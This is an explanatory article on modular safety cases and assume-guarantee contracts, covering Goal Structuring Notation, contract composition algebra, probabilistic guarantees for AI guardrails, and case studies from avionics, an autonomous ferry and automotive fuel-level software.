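# Modular safety cases and assume-guarantee contracts for AI components

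## Safety cases, contracts and what it takes to discharge an assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators of aircraft, railways and medical devices often ask for one before a product goes into service. Unlike someone filling in a compliance checklist, its authors have to explain why their evidence supports their conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge the explanation as well as the evidence.

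Few large systems come from one company. A car maker buys its braking software from one firm and its cameras from another, and a business that runs a chatbot often rents the underlying language model from an AI laboratory. The company that provides a component is the supplier, and the company that builds it into a system and is responsible for the whole is the integrator. Engineers can split the safety case along the same lines into modules, which are self-contained parts of the argument, each usually about one component and each with a published interface. It makes sense for the supplier to write the module about its own product, but the supplier rarely knows where the product will be used, so the module rests on assumptions about the surroundings. Somebody then has to discharge those assumptions, which means showing with evidence that they hold in the system actually being built.

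For a pump, the assumption might be a supply voltage, which the integrator can discharge by measuring it with a voltmeter. The supplier of an AI component may have to make assumptions about the language people write in, the instructions the integrator gives the model, or how many users are malicious, and it is much less clear how to check these.

### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a popular way to diagram a safety argument. It came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains its definition. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context is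 what the reader needs to interpret a claim. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked with an A, is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context and assumptions.

Here is a small argument about an imaginary factory press, put together around some of the standard's sample elements:

- Top goal: the press is acceptably safe to operate.
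- Strategy: argue by the elimination of all hazards.
- Context of the strategy: the list of identified hazards.
- Assumption behind the strategy: the engineers have identified all credible hazards.
- Goal under the strategy: the press cannot close while its guard is open. (Each further hazard on the list gets a goal of its own.)
- Solution under that goal: a fault tree, which traces the hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

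A sceptical reader can follow the argument down to the fault tree and dispute it there, but the assumption has no support beneath it to examine. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, such as the press restarting by itself after a power cut, the top goal may be false even though every other element in the diagram is true. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth. The notation does forbid loops in the diagram, so no goal can support itself, directly or through others.

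When several parties share a safety argument, an author can no longer simply leave an assumption unsupported. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, gives an example in which one module concludes that all hazards have been identified, and another takes this as context when arguing that the identified hazards are under control. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the same sentence is then an assumption (an oval) in one module's diagram and a claim (a rectangle) with evidence beneath it in the other's. Kelly proposed extra GSN symbols for modules and a list of what each module must publish: the claims it supports, its evidence, the context it assumes, and whatever it needs from other modules. Modules must publish their context because two modules can each be sound and still contradict each other, for instance if the software and system teams assumed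 different patterns of use.

Kelly compared this interface to the "rely" and "guarantee" conditions that computer scientists attach to programs. A rely condition states what a program may assume about outside interference, and a guarantee condition states what it then delivers. In a safety case, both are written in English, and a reviewer has to judge whether they fit together. Computer scientists have a version in which the fit can be calculated.

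### Contracts as pairs of sets

In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) combined the scattered work on such conditions into one theory, with car and aircraft makers and their suppliers in mind. They write that trouble between these firms often arises because nobody fully described the conditions in which the supplier's part would have to work. For example, the supplier may not know about a failure mode or about another program that competes for the same processor. They propose a contract in which one half explicitly states all of these conditions.

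A contract is a pair (A, G), an assumption and a guarantee. To give the pair an exact meaning, start from the set of everything that could conceivably happen at a component's boundary. Each member of the set is a behaviour, one complete record of inputs and outputs. A is the subset of behaviours in which the surroundings are as the component needs them to be, and G is the subset in which the component does what its supplier promised. The component itself is a set too, namely the behaviours that it can actually display. Call it M. The component meets the contract if

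M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which is to say that every behaviour of the component within the assumption is also within the guarantee.

Suppose a firm sells a program that screens messages for harmful content. The firm guarantees a verdict within 200 milliseconds, assuming that no message is longer than 4,000 characters. A program that answers messages within that limit in 150 milliseconds but hangs forever on a message of 4,001 characters still meets this contract, because the firm promises nothing if the assumption fails. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) expresses this logically by having the guarantees hold "ipso facto" whenever the assumptions do not.

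That leaves room for abuse, because any component meets a contract whose assumption is impossible to satisfy. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) follows the usual practice of calling a contract compatible only if at least one valid environment for it exists. This rules out impossible assumptions, but it still allows the more likely case, a contract that is useless in practice because its assumption is so narrow that hardly any real system satisfies it.

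The guarantee G counts as met whenever the assumption A fails, so we can replace G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is everything outside A. For the screening program, the guarantee becomes "a verdict within 200 milliseconds, or the message was too long". A contract in this form is called saturated. Saturation does not change which components meet the contract or which environments are acceptable, but the usual formulas for comparing and combining contracts depend on it.

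A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if its assumption is weaker (A ⊆ A′) and its guarantee is stronger (G′ ⊆ G). Any component that meets the refined contract also meets the original, so an integrator can swap in the new component without invalidating the parts of the safety case that relied on the old contract. For example, a contract for a screening program that accepts up to 8,000 characters and answers within 150 milliseconds refines the one above. A contract for a program that answers within 50 milliseconds but accepts only 2,000 characters does not, because its assumption is stronger.

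### How one component discharges another's assumption

Now connect two components with saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). If both work as promised, both guarantees hold, so the guarantee of the pair is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂.

The assumption of the pair takes more thought. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, put the requirement in words: the first component together with the outside world must be an acceptable environment for the second, and the second together with the outside world must be one for the first. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, write this as a search for the largest set A such that

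A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂.

They look for the largest set because a larger set makes a weaker assumption, and the integrator wants to require as little as possible of the environment.

The first condition lets A contain any behaviour in A₁. It also lets in any behaviour outside G₂, since such a behaviour cannot occur while the second component works as promised. The second condition is the mirror image, so the largest A is (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂) ∩ (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁). Saturation now helps. Everything outside G₁ already lies in A₁, and everything outside G₂ in A₂, and the expression shrinks to

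A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The second half of this formula makes it possible to discharge an assumption. Suppose the screening program, or filter, assumes that its text is English, and the integrator puts a language detector in front of it. The detector guarantees that it passes on only English text, assuming that the text arrives in a standard character encoding. The detector is part of the filter's surroundings, and text in other languages reaches the filter only if the detector breaks its guarantee. The integrator therefore doesn't need the text entering the pair to be English. In effect, it needs to be in the standard encoding. The detector's guarantee has discharged the filter's assumption, but the detector's own assumption remains. Each such step moves the assumptions outward, and the integrator hopes to reach one that is easy to check.

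An integrator who applies the short formula to contracts that nobody has saturated can end up promising too much. For the program with the 4,000-character limit, it would produce a system-level promise of a verdict within 200 milliseconds on messages of any length, which the supplier never offered. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a longer formula that builds the saturation in:

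A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂), with G = (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂).

An integrator who has a contract for the whole system and has already bought a filter can also run the calculation backwards to find the contract that the missing component must meet. Incer and colleagues give a formula for this, called the quotient. The missing component may rely on the system's assumption and the filter's guarantee, and it must deliver the system's guarantee and the filter's assumption. Provided the supplier wrote it down, the filter's assumption of English text therefore becomes a requirement in the detector's specification, even if the integrator overlooked it in the filter's documentation.

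Mutual assumptions are dangerous. Suppose the filter needs English text from the detector, and the detector needs the filter to answer promptly, because otherwise its queue overflows and it lets messages through unchecked. If a foreign message gets through, the filter hangs, the queue overflows, and more foreign messages get through. Under its own contract, each supplier can point out that the other's component failed first, so neither is in breach. The formulas give the same result. The composed guarantee is "both promises hold or both fail", and the composed assumption only excludes the case where both fail, which nobody outside the system can ensure.

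Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove that the contracts for the parts of a network of controllers together guarantee the specification of the whole if and only if two conditions hold. Any part that meets its own specification must thereby satisfy what its neighbours assume about it, and the assumptions that a neighbour could actually violate must not form a loop. The second condition corresponds to GSN's ban on circular support. An alternative is to require each component to keep its guarantee for one time step longer than its assumption has held, so that a failure cannot serve as its own excuse. However, Kanno and colleagues point out that no known method builds such controllers for temporal specifications in general.

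### When the guarantee is a percentage

So far a behaviour has been either inside the guarantee or outside it, but suppliers of AI components can usually say only how often a behaviour occurs. A filter like the one above is a guardrail, a separate model or program that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. No honest supplier would guarantee that it catches everything.

Suppose instead that it catches 95% of harmful messages, assuming English text. The detector sends whatever it takes to be another language to human reviewers, but it makes mistakes, and 1% of the harmful messages that reach the filter are not in English. About that 1% the supplier has promised nothing, so the integrator has to count it as missed. The contract supports a catch rate of

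0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405,

or 94.05%. The true rate may be better. If the filter happened to catch every one of the foreign messages, it would be 95.05%. But the integrator has no grounds for claiming more than 94.05% in a safety case.

The loss is only about one percentage point because the 1% is a share of the *harmful* messages. The supplier of a language detector would more naturally quote an error rate over all messages. Suppose 10,000 messages get past the detector, of which 200 are harmful and 100, or 1%, are not in English. If harm and language are independent, about two of the 200 harmful messages are not in English, which is 1%, and the figure of 94.05% holds. If all 100 non-English messages are harmful, only 100 harmful messages are in English. The filter catches 95 of those, so the contract supports a catch rate of only 95 out of 200, or 47.5%.

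The detector has the same error rate in both cases. People who want to get something past a filter have good reason to write in a language it handles badly, so the second case is the one to worry about. An integrator can't discharge the assumption just by matching "assuming English text" in one data sheet with "99% of output is English" in the other.

The plain algebra can handle percentages if we treat a whole month of traffic as a single behaviour. That behaviour lies in G if the filter caught at least 95% of the month's harmful messages. Researchers have also built probabilities into the contracts themselves. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) was an early attempt. With either approach, the integrator still needs evidence about the traffic.

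### Inputs, settings and populations

How hard that evidence is to get depends on what sort of assumption the supplier has made.

Some assumptions concern each input by itself, such as that a message is in English or has at most 4,000 characters. A program can check each input while the system runs and refuse or redirect any that fail. The length check is exact, but the language check is a fallible model with assumptions of its own, which is where the troublesome 1% came from. Still, each violation of an input assumption is tied to a specific time and message, so an engineer can look it up afterwards.

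Other assumptions concern settings that the integrator fixes at installation, such as the model version, the score above which the filter blocks a message, or the system prompt (the standing instructions an integrator gives a language model before any user's message). The integrator can check these once, and again after every change, but only if the supplier stated the assumptions specifically. A computer can compare a system prompt with a reference text almost instantly, whereas a team could spend weeks assessing whether "the system prompt does not encourage harmful answers" and still disagree. Some software assembles the prompt afresh for each conversation, inserting the customer's name and latest orders. The integrator then has to treat the changing part as an input rather than a setting, and check it every time.

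The third sort of assumption is about a population or a distribution, so no single input can violate it. The most important case is the user population, including how many users will try to misuse the system and with what skill. The filter's 95% catch rate depends on such an assumption, namely that the mix of harmful messages in use will match the mix in the supplier's test set. Suppose that 90% of the harmful messages in the test set were plain abuse, of which the filter catches 98%, and 10% were abuse in coded language, of which it catches 68%. The average is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. If an integrator installs the filter on a platform where half of the harmful messages are coded, the average falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.83. This happens even if every message is in English and short enough, so checking messages one at a time would not reveal the violated assumption.

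An integrator can sample the traffic, with the modest aim of showing that fewer than 1% of the harmful messages reaching the filter are in a language other than English. If the true share were 1%, a random sample of 300 harmful messages would contain no non-English ones with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. So 300 harmful messages, all in English, would be fair evidence. But they must be drawn at random from all the harmful messages, including those the filter missed, so people have to read unsorted traffic. If 2% of messages are harmful, they will have to read about 15,000 to find 300.

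A sample of the platform's traffic describes only last month's users. The integrator needs the safety case before launch, when there is no traffic to sample, and after launch misusers learn what works, so their messages change. The supplier cannot compare its test set with the traffic either, because it cannot see the platform. The integrator often does not know what was in the test set, so it has nothing to compare its sample with unless the supplier publishes the mix of messages behind the 95%.

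Sometimes the integrator can avoid the problem by enforcing a condition in place of estimating it. A supplier might assume that few users will make hundreds of attempts in a day to get round the filter. That is a claim about a population, and nobody can verify it in advance. A limit of 20 messages a day per account is a setting, and any engineer can confirm that it is switched on. (It does not stop one person from opening 50 accounts, so a bit of the population assumption survives.)

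Contracts for AI agents, models that act through software tools, show what is possible when the relevant facts appear at the interface. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. They build both from tests that a program can evaluate on the record of the agent's actions, and they report a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, which shows whether the fault lies with the policy service or the agent. However, no test of a single tool call can reveal how many of the customers asking for refunds are lying.

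A filter's supplier can name a language and a maximum length, and an agent's supplier can name an authorization service. It is harder to know what to write in the contract when the guarantee depends on a test set, a system prompt and a guess about the users. Can the supplier of an AI component write assumptions that an integrator can discharge?

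## An avionics consortium links safety-case modules by contract

In integrated modular avionics, several applications share one set of aircraft computers, and engineers can move an application to another processor or add a new one years later. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, pointed out that this flexibility is hard to reconcile with the usual safety case, which describes one fixed configuration. Writing a case that covers every possible configuration is impractical for all but the smallest systems. A team that covers only one has to write a new case when the configuration changes, which loses much of the benefit of flexible hardware.

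In 2006 the UK Ministry of Defence paid the Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium of aerospace companies that includes BAE Systems and General Dynamics UK, to develop a modular safety argument for an aircraft system, using the modular version of GSN that Tim Kelly had proposed in 2001. According to *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, a paper from the project by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, the companies wanted the cost of re-certification (getting a changed system approved again) to depend on the size of the change. They had found that, except for trivial changes, it depended on the size of the whole system, and for many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification.

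The trial covered the mission computer software of an aircraft that the ministry was buying from BAE Systems. Engineers wrote the modular safety case alongside a conventional one, which kept the risk to the aircraft programme low. The modular version could replace the conventional one once the method had matured.

### How one module refers to another

Kelly explained the notation with an imaginary System X that performs three safety-related functions, A, B and C. The top-level module claims that System X is acceptably safe and argues for this function by function. It deals with each function differently:

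- For function A it uses a module reference, which names the module that supports the claim but not the particular goal inside it.
- For function B it uses an away goal, which is a copy of one specific goal in another module, labelled with that module's name.
- It leaves the goal for function C undeveloped, with a diamond underneath to show that it still needs support.

Arguing function by function makes sense only if the functions don't interfere with each other. The strategy therefore has another away goal, "All functions are independent", attached as context, and a separate module argues for that goal.

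Each module also has a published interface. This module's interface lists one goal that the module addresses (System X is acceptably safe), one item of context (the list of safety-related functions), one goal that still needs support (function C) and three dependencies on other modules. It lists no evidence because the module has none of its own.

Goals that appear in a module's interface are public, and other modules may rely on them. The rest are private. Having fewer public goals makes it easier for engineers to work out who a change affects, but harder to reuse the module elsewhere. IAWG recommended keeping the number low and letting only a module's owner make a private goal public, so an integrator who wants to rely on a private goal has to ask the owner. A module's context must always be public, even where it is attached deep inside the argument.

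IAWG's engineers found that each of these symbols had a drawback in use. An away goal shows the reader where the support is, but it fixes the link. If the supplier of the computing platform restructures its argument, the application team may have to edit its own module even though the application hasn't changed. A module reference is only slightly more flexible, because the author still has to name the supporting module in advance. An undeveloped goal leaves the choice of supporting module open, but it looks the same whether another module will support it or the author hasn't finished the argument. It keeps its diamond even after the integrator has found the support.

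### A table with no room for reasons

Kelly's method records the match between modules in a separate document, the safety argument contract. The integrator first matches goals that need support with public goals that could provide it, then checks that the modules' context and evidence are consistent, and finally checks that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. Kelly proposed recording the results in a table.

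IAWG's main example is about applications that share a computer. The Applications module needs the claim that the architecture prevents undesired communications between applications. The Architecture module offers a claim about partitioning, which means keeping programs apart so that, for instance, one cannot overwrite another's memory or use up its processor time. For this example, Kelly's table would look roughly like this:

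| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participating modules | Applications; Architecture |
| Goal that needs support | No undesired communications (Applications) |
| Goal that addresses it | Partitioning (Architecture) |
| Context and evidence held to be consistent | Identifiers of the relevant items in both modules |
| Cross-references resolved | None |

In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report that the engineers found the table hard to use because they were unsure what it should cover and couldn't fit in all the information they needed. It had no place for the reasoning that links the two claims. Partitioning doesn't guarantee the absence of undesired communication. Two programs with separate memory might still disturb each other over a shared data bus, for example, so somebody has to explain why the partitioning is good enough. Inside a single module, the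 author would draw a strategy and justify it, but the table only puts two names in the same row.

The diagram also did not show the table, so a reviewer who followed the argument down through the Applications module would reach a goal with nothing beneath it and no sign that a contract existed.

### A contract drawn as an argument

IAWG replaced the table with a small GSN module that has its own symbol. In the Applications module, the goal about undesired communications now points to "Contract Z" rather than to a supporting module. Contract Z starts with a copy of that goal, with a strategy and a copy of the Architecture module's partitioning goal below it. A justification explains why the partitioning goal supports the first goal. If the Architecture team reorganises its argument, the integrator revises Contract Z without changing the Applications module.

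This required an exception to the rules of GSN. Normally, nobody may add support beneath an away goal, because the support belongs with the original goal in the other module. A contract module supplies support that the original goal lacks, so IAWG allowed support beneath away goals only in contract modules.

Contract Z must also state the context of both goals. The goal that needs support inherits context from every goal above it in its own module. For the goal that provides support, the integrator must also check for context below it. In IAWG's example, a context note below the partitioning goal limits the argument to partitions p and q, although the goal itself appears to cover every partition of the computer. This limitation applies to the whole claim, so Contract Z has to include it.

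Suppose an integrator installs a third application in partition r. The two modules may both be faultless, since the Applications team correctly stated what it needed and the Architecture team correctly stated what it had shown. But nobody has shown that partition r is isolated, so the claim about undesired communications fails for the system as a whole. The assumption "partitions p and q" is precise enough that an integrator can check it against the list of partitions in use within minutes, provided that someone has copied the note from deep inside the Architecture module into the contract.

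### When the contexts don't match

Kelly asked the integrator to confirm that the combined context of the modules was consistent. This would be easiest if both modules stated the same context, but Fenn and colleagues say that this is unrealistic when separate teams in different fields have written them. For instance, the Architecture module may refer to operating system modes that the Applications team may not know exist. This mismatch doesn't prove that the partitioning claim is the wrong support.

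They replace matching with two requirements. All the context must be capable of being true at the same time, and the supporting claim must satisfy the other claim throughout the context in which that other claim is needed. If N is the set of conditions in which the claim is needed, and S is the set of conditions in which the supporting argument holds, we can write these as

N ∩ S ≠ ∅ and N ⊆ S.

The second is much harder to meet. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's GSN standard gives the example of a property that must hold seven days a week, with a supporting argument that covers only Monday to Friday. The two contexts are compatible, since both hold on a Tuesday. But however good the weekday evidence is, the contract is invalid because N includes Saturday and Sunday and S doesn't.

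In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C, so the whole argument could hold only at exactly 20°C. Kelly advised authors not to restrict context more than they need to, and compared a module to a mains adaptor, which is useful in more places if it works from 110 to 250 volts than if it works only from 110 to 120.

The operating system modes are harder because N and S describe different things. Suppose the partitioning argument holds only in normal mode. The Applications module doesn't mention modes, so taken literally its claim has to hold in all of them, including any maintenance mode that relaxes the partitioning. The integrator therefore needs a further claim, such as that the computer cannot leave normal mode in flight, and evidence for it. Neither team would have thought to provide this by itself, because the Applications team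 didn't know about the modes and the Architecture team didn't know what the applications needed.

Fenn and colleagues wrote that context compatibility "requires further work", and the GSN standard suggests that it still does. The SCSC group's 2021 version of the standard includes contract modules, keeps Kelly's table for simple cases and adds a separate check that the support is sufficient. It also requires a module's interface to include all context relevant to a public goal, even context attached elsewhere in the argument. But it calls deciding which context matters "extremely difficult for complex systems", and suggests checklists based on past errors. One of its examples is a difference in speed between the processor used for testing and the one in the product. A test report could easily omit this difference because the people who ran the test had no reason to think about it.

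Commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty. According to *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a module may publish different interfaces to different parties, for example to protect a supplier's intellectual property, but each interface must include the context of every goal it lists. The supplier must therefore disclose the limits of its claims even if it hides the argument for them. An integrator who cannot see the argument has to trust the supplier to have found all the limits, including any equivalent of the note about p and q.

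### What a change costs

Kelly had predicted how far changes would spread through a modular safety case for a generic avionics platform. If engineers modified one application, they would have to update one module and could leave the other 13 alone. If they added an application, they would have to add one module and update two others, leaving 12 unchanged. Both predictions assume that the updated modules keep their interfaces. Changes to the shared foundations spread further. In Kelly's smaller example with four modules, a new memory management scheme could affect all four because it might give applications new ways to interfere with each other.

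These were estimates on paper, whereas IAWG's trial came closer to practice. The group drew its module boundaries with likely changes in mind, such as new requirements from the ministry, requests from air and ground crew, and obsolete hardware. It also recorded what each piece of software guaranteed and depended on, so that one piece's guarantee could be linked to another's dependency. After a change, engineers would re-examine only the guarantees and dependencies it affected. This is safe only if nobody has missed a dependency. IAWG identified dependencies manually, which it considered adequate for this system, but said that higher-risk systems would need a more formal method.

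Neither of IAWG's two papers reports a measured saving, and Fenn and colleagues describe the reduction in cost as their "assertion". They say the trial showed that a modular safety case was feasible, but incremental certification, in which engineers re-certify only what a change affects, was still under development. The papers acknowledge that the approach adds costs, including a lot of extra analysis at the start, and warn that a small system may never recover them. The benefit also depends on predicting the right changes, because a boundary drawn to contain one kind of change may not contain another.

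The group later set out its method as the Modular Software Safety Case process, which has eight steps, from forecasting changes over the product's life to appraising the revised safety case. In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat found that the guidance doesn't explain in detail how to work out which parts of a safety case a change affects, even though this is the stage where the savings should appear. The example in the guidance shows only the results of that analysis.

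Jaradat and colleagues tried the process on a component from the truck maker Scania, using a hypothetical change that merged two software tasks. One module was absorbed into another and parts of two more became suspect, so the module boundaries did not contain the change. To help engineers find the affected parts, they added version numbers to the contracts and the evidence. If a test used version 3.2 of the code and the product now contains version 3.3, engineers can see that the test is out of date. An expert still has to decide whether the old result is good enough. They suggested that software could check the versions, but they had not built any and reported no savings.

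### Contracts for a ferry

IAWG's dependencies and guarantees closely resemble the assume-guarantee contracts of computer science, but its engineers wrote them in ordinary language and linked them by judgement. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), researchers at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, combine the two approaches in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. They start with a formal analysis of which component assumes and guarantees what, and derive the layout of the safety case from it. Each component gets a module containing the argument from its assumptions to its guarantee. Each link between components also gets a module, containing the argument that a guarantee or assumption on one side is enough to establish an assumption on the other. These link modules do the same job as IAWG's Contract Z. Their example system has three components and four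 links, so it needs eight modules: one for the system, three for the components and four for the links.

One advantage is that most of the people involved don't need to know any contract theory. A sensor specialist receives a list of assumptions and a guarantee, and has to show that the guarantee follows from the assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud also argue that a module needs no further work after a change as long as its assumptions stay the same. They give no measurements of how much work this saves. Jaradat and colleagues had already doubted that safety-case modules should match components one to one, because evidence, development processes and company departments often divide along other lines. DNV's layout may suit a new system with clear divisions of responsibility better than an old one.

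McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe an application to an autonomous ferry. They first tried to write a single safety case for its navigation and found it impractical. The argument needed too many elements with too many dependencies, and the companies that shared responsibility didn't necessarily want to show each other all the details. So they divided it up. In outline, the contracts were:

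| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Properties and behaviour of obstacles relevant to the location | Predicted data on obstacles; data on the ferry's own state |
| Motion planning | A valid route and safe distance; all estimated obstacle data; the ferry's own state; a positioning system that carries out its commands | A safe minimum distance from obstacles; the next command |
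| Dynamic positioning | A desired position and motion for the ferry | The ferry manoeuvres accordingly |
| Ferry deployer | (None listed) | A valid route and safe distance in the configuration |

The last row assigns a guarantee to an organisation. The motion planning software cannot check whether a route is sensible, so whoever deploys the ferry must guarantee that it is. Dividing the system this way also meant the team did not have to analyse everything at once. The dynamic positioning system was complicated, but it had already been assured and had a good record, so the team could concentrate on how it interacted with the newer parts.

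McGeorge and Glomsrud then ask two questions. For each contract, could the guarantee fail even though all the assumptions are true? For each link, could the assumption be false even though the guarantee meant to establish it is true? Suppose the sensors miss a kayak. The motion planner assumes that it receives all *estimated* obstacle data. That assumption is still true because there is no estimated data for the kayak, but the ferry may hit it. The first question exposes this problem, and the obvious remedy is to change the assumption so that it covers data on all obstacles above a certain size.

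The link then fails the second question, because the situational awareness system is guaranteed only to provide predictions, with no figure for how many obstacles it will miss. Its supplier could improve the sensors and offer a stronger guarantee. Otherwise the planner has to be designed around a weaker assumption, which probably requires a change elsewhere, such as a lower speed or a route away from the kayaks. McGeorge and Glomsrud expect the companies to settle such gaps by negotiation.

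## A fuel-level component reused in vehicles its makers did not foresee

The companies working on DNV's ferry could negotiate over gaps between their contracts because they all knew which ferry they were building. A supplier of a reusable component, however, has to write its assumptions before it knows what the component will go into.

Graydon and Bate (2014), in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, work through this problem using an example inspired by a real system, software that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. A driver who trusts a wrong fuel gauge may run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control once the engine loses power. They rate this hazard as ASIL C, the second highest of the four automotive safety integrity levels in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems.

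In their example, a sensor in the tank produces a voltage, which a converter turns into a number. A program called the sensor reader turns each number into a percentage, and an estimator smooths out the effect of fuel sloshing. The result goes over the vehicle's network to a second computer, which drives the gauge and the low-fuel lamp. Manufacturers use variants of the system in several vehicles. The tanks differ in size and shape, and the fuel may be diesel, petrol or liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which needs another type of sensor. The processors vary too, partly because chip makers keep updating their products.

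Reusing the code alone would save little. Graydon and Bate point out that producing and checking certification evidence costs far more than writing the software, so a company needs to reuse the evidence as well.

### One type, many instances

Graydon and Bate distinguish the component type, the reusable component as supplied, from the component instance, the same component installed in a particular system. The instance inherits the contracts of its type, and the type and the instance each need their own qualification.

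To qualify the type, the supplier provides evidence that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do, and an assessor confirms that the evidence is adequate. Ideally, the type is qualified only once. To qualify an instance, the integrator checks that the declared assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. The integrator must also search for violations of undeclared assumptions and consider whether the component could contribute to a hazard in a new way.

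Only part of the supplier's evidence carries over to a new vehicle. Only the compiled program running on the chip can affect safety, but suppliers often distribute source code, which each integrator compiles for its own processor. A compiler bug or a wrong setting can introduce a new fault, so the integrator has to run the unit tests again even if nobody has changed the code.

The test plan is easier to reuse. If an inspection has shown that the plan covers certain requirements, that remains true on any chip, so Graydon and Bate write it as a contract with no assumptions. They suggest giving the component two argument modules, one that the supplier completes and certifies, and one that is a template with gaps for test results from the new hardware. The plan is still not entirely reusable, because good tests try values at the edges of the permitted range, and for the sensor reader those edges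 depend on which numbers mean "empty" and "full" in a particular tank.

### Two contracts for the sensor reader

One contract for the sensor reader component type describes what the reader computes, and another describes its worst-case execution time, the longest that a task can take to run.

| Field | Function | Execution time |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | The platform assumptions listed below | Compiler GCC 4.2 with optimisation off (-O0); Freescale MPC 5554 chip at 200 ± 4 MHz; caches off; no interruptions |
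| Guarantee | The output follows the formula below | The task UpdateFL takes at most 1 millisecond in the worst case |
| Confidence | Evidence will be suitable for ASIL C | Informative only |
| Status | Design target, may change | Design target, may change |

The formula in the first contract is

fₒ = max(0, min(100, ⌊100 × (fᵢ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)⌋)),

where fᵢ is the number from the converter, f_min and f_max are the numbers for an empty and a full tank, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that an empty tank gives 30 and a full one 230. A reading of 130 then gives 50%. If an electrical fault pushes the reading up to 250, the formula gives 110 before the upper limit reduces it to 100, and the component reports a full tank. It has kept its guarantee, but the driver may be about to run out of fuel. Graydon and Bate warn about this kind of misunderstanding. An engineer who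 thinks that the component gives no output after a hardware error, when it actually gives the maximum, could miss a hazard.

Their examples of platform assumptions are:

- A float-type fuel sensor feeds a converter with at least 8 bits and 10 kilohertz, which the software can read through a named interface.
- The chip has a single processor.
- No interrupt handler (a routine that breaks into other programs to deal with an urgent event) alters the sensor reader's memory.

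An integrator can check the first two against a parts list. Someone installing the component in an LPG vehicle would see at once that the sensor is the wrong type. The third requires examining the other software on the chip, but it is still a definite statement about that software.

Graydon and Bate added the last two fields to the usual assumption and guarantee. The status field records whether a figure is likely to change, so that other engineers know whether to rely on it yet. The confidence field records how good the evidence behind the guarantee is, or will be. A contract can rate well on one and badly on the other. In their example, a memory contract guarantees that the sensor reader occupies no more than 4 KiB of program memory on a named chip. Its status is "confirmed" because the figure comes from a finished product, but its confidence is still "informative only".

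ASIL is a rough measure of confidence. Graydon and Bate call it "flawed but serviceable" within one company, where everybody follows the same manual. It is less useful between companies, because an integrator cannot tell from the label what the supplier did to earn it. Graydon and Bate also looked at statistical alternatives and found none that suited every case of reuse.

### A time limit that cannot support a safety case

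The timing contract's assumptions specify the compiler version, the optimisation setting, the chip and the clock rate to within 2%. An assume-guarantee contract is ordinarily read to mean that an integrator who meets all the assumptions can rely on the guarantee, in this case the one millisecond. Graydon and Bate, however, write that such a contract should not claim high confidence "even where the assumptions are satisfied".

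Graydon and Bate think it unlikely that developers could ever state the assumptions completely enough for timing evidence from one system to hold in another, because too many things affect how long a program takes. Two chips with different caches, or different ways of guessing which instruction comes next, can execute the same instructions with identical results but at different speeds. The integrator therefore has to measure again, and it may then make more sense to time a whole thread of the finished software than each component in it.

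The figure is still useful for choosing components. An integrator with only half a millisecond to spare would probably choose another component, while one with five milliseconds could go ahead. If the new chip is a later model than the one in the contract, the second integrator could time a prototype early, before a timing problem becomes expensive to fix. Marking the contract "informative only" stops anyone from copying the figure into the safety case as if it were proven.

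### Why the stated assumptions are not enough

Timing is an extreme case, but Graydon and Bate also argue more generally against relying on a supplier's list, because hazards exist only at the level of the whole system. The fuel estimator "has neither mass nor energy" and can't hurt anyone by itself. It becomes dangerous only because a driver misled by the gauge may run out of fuel, and the vehicle is hard to control without engine power. The supplier may know none of this about a future vehicle, so its safety contracts are guesses about what will matter. For example, if a component briefly suspends all interrupts and the first customer didn't care, the supplier might not think to mention it, but the next customer's system might depend on a prompt response to an interrupt.

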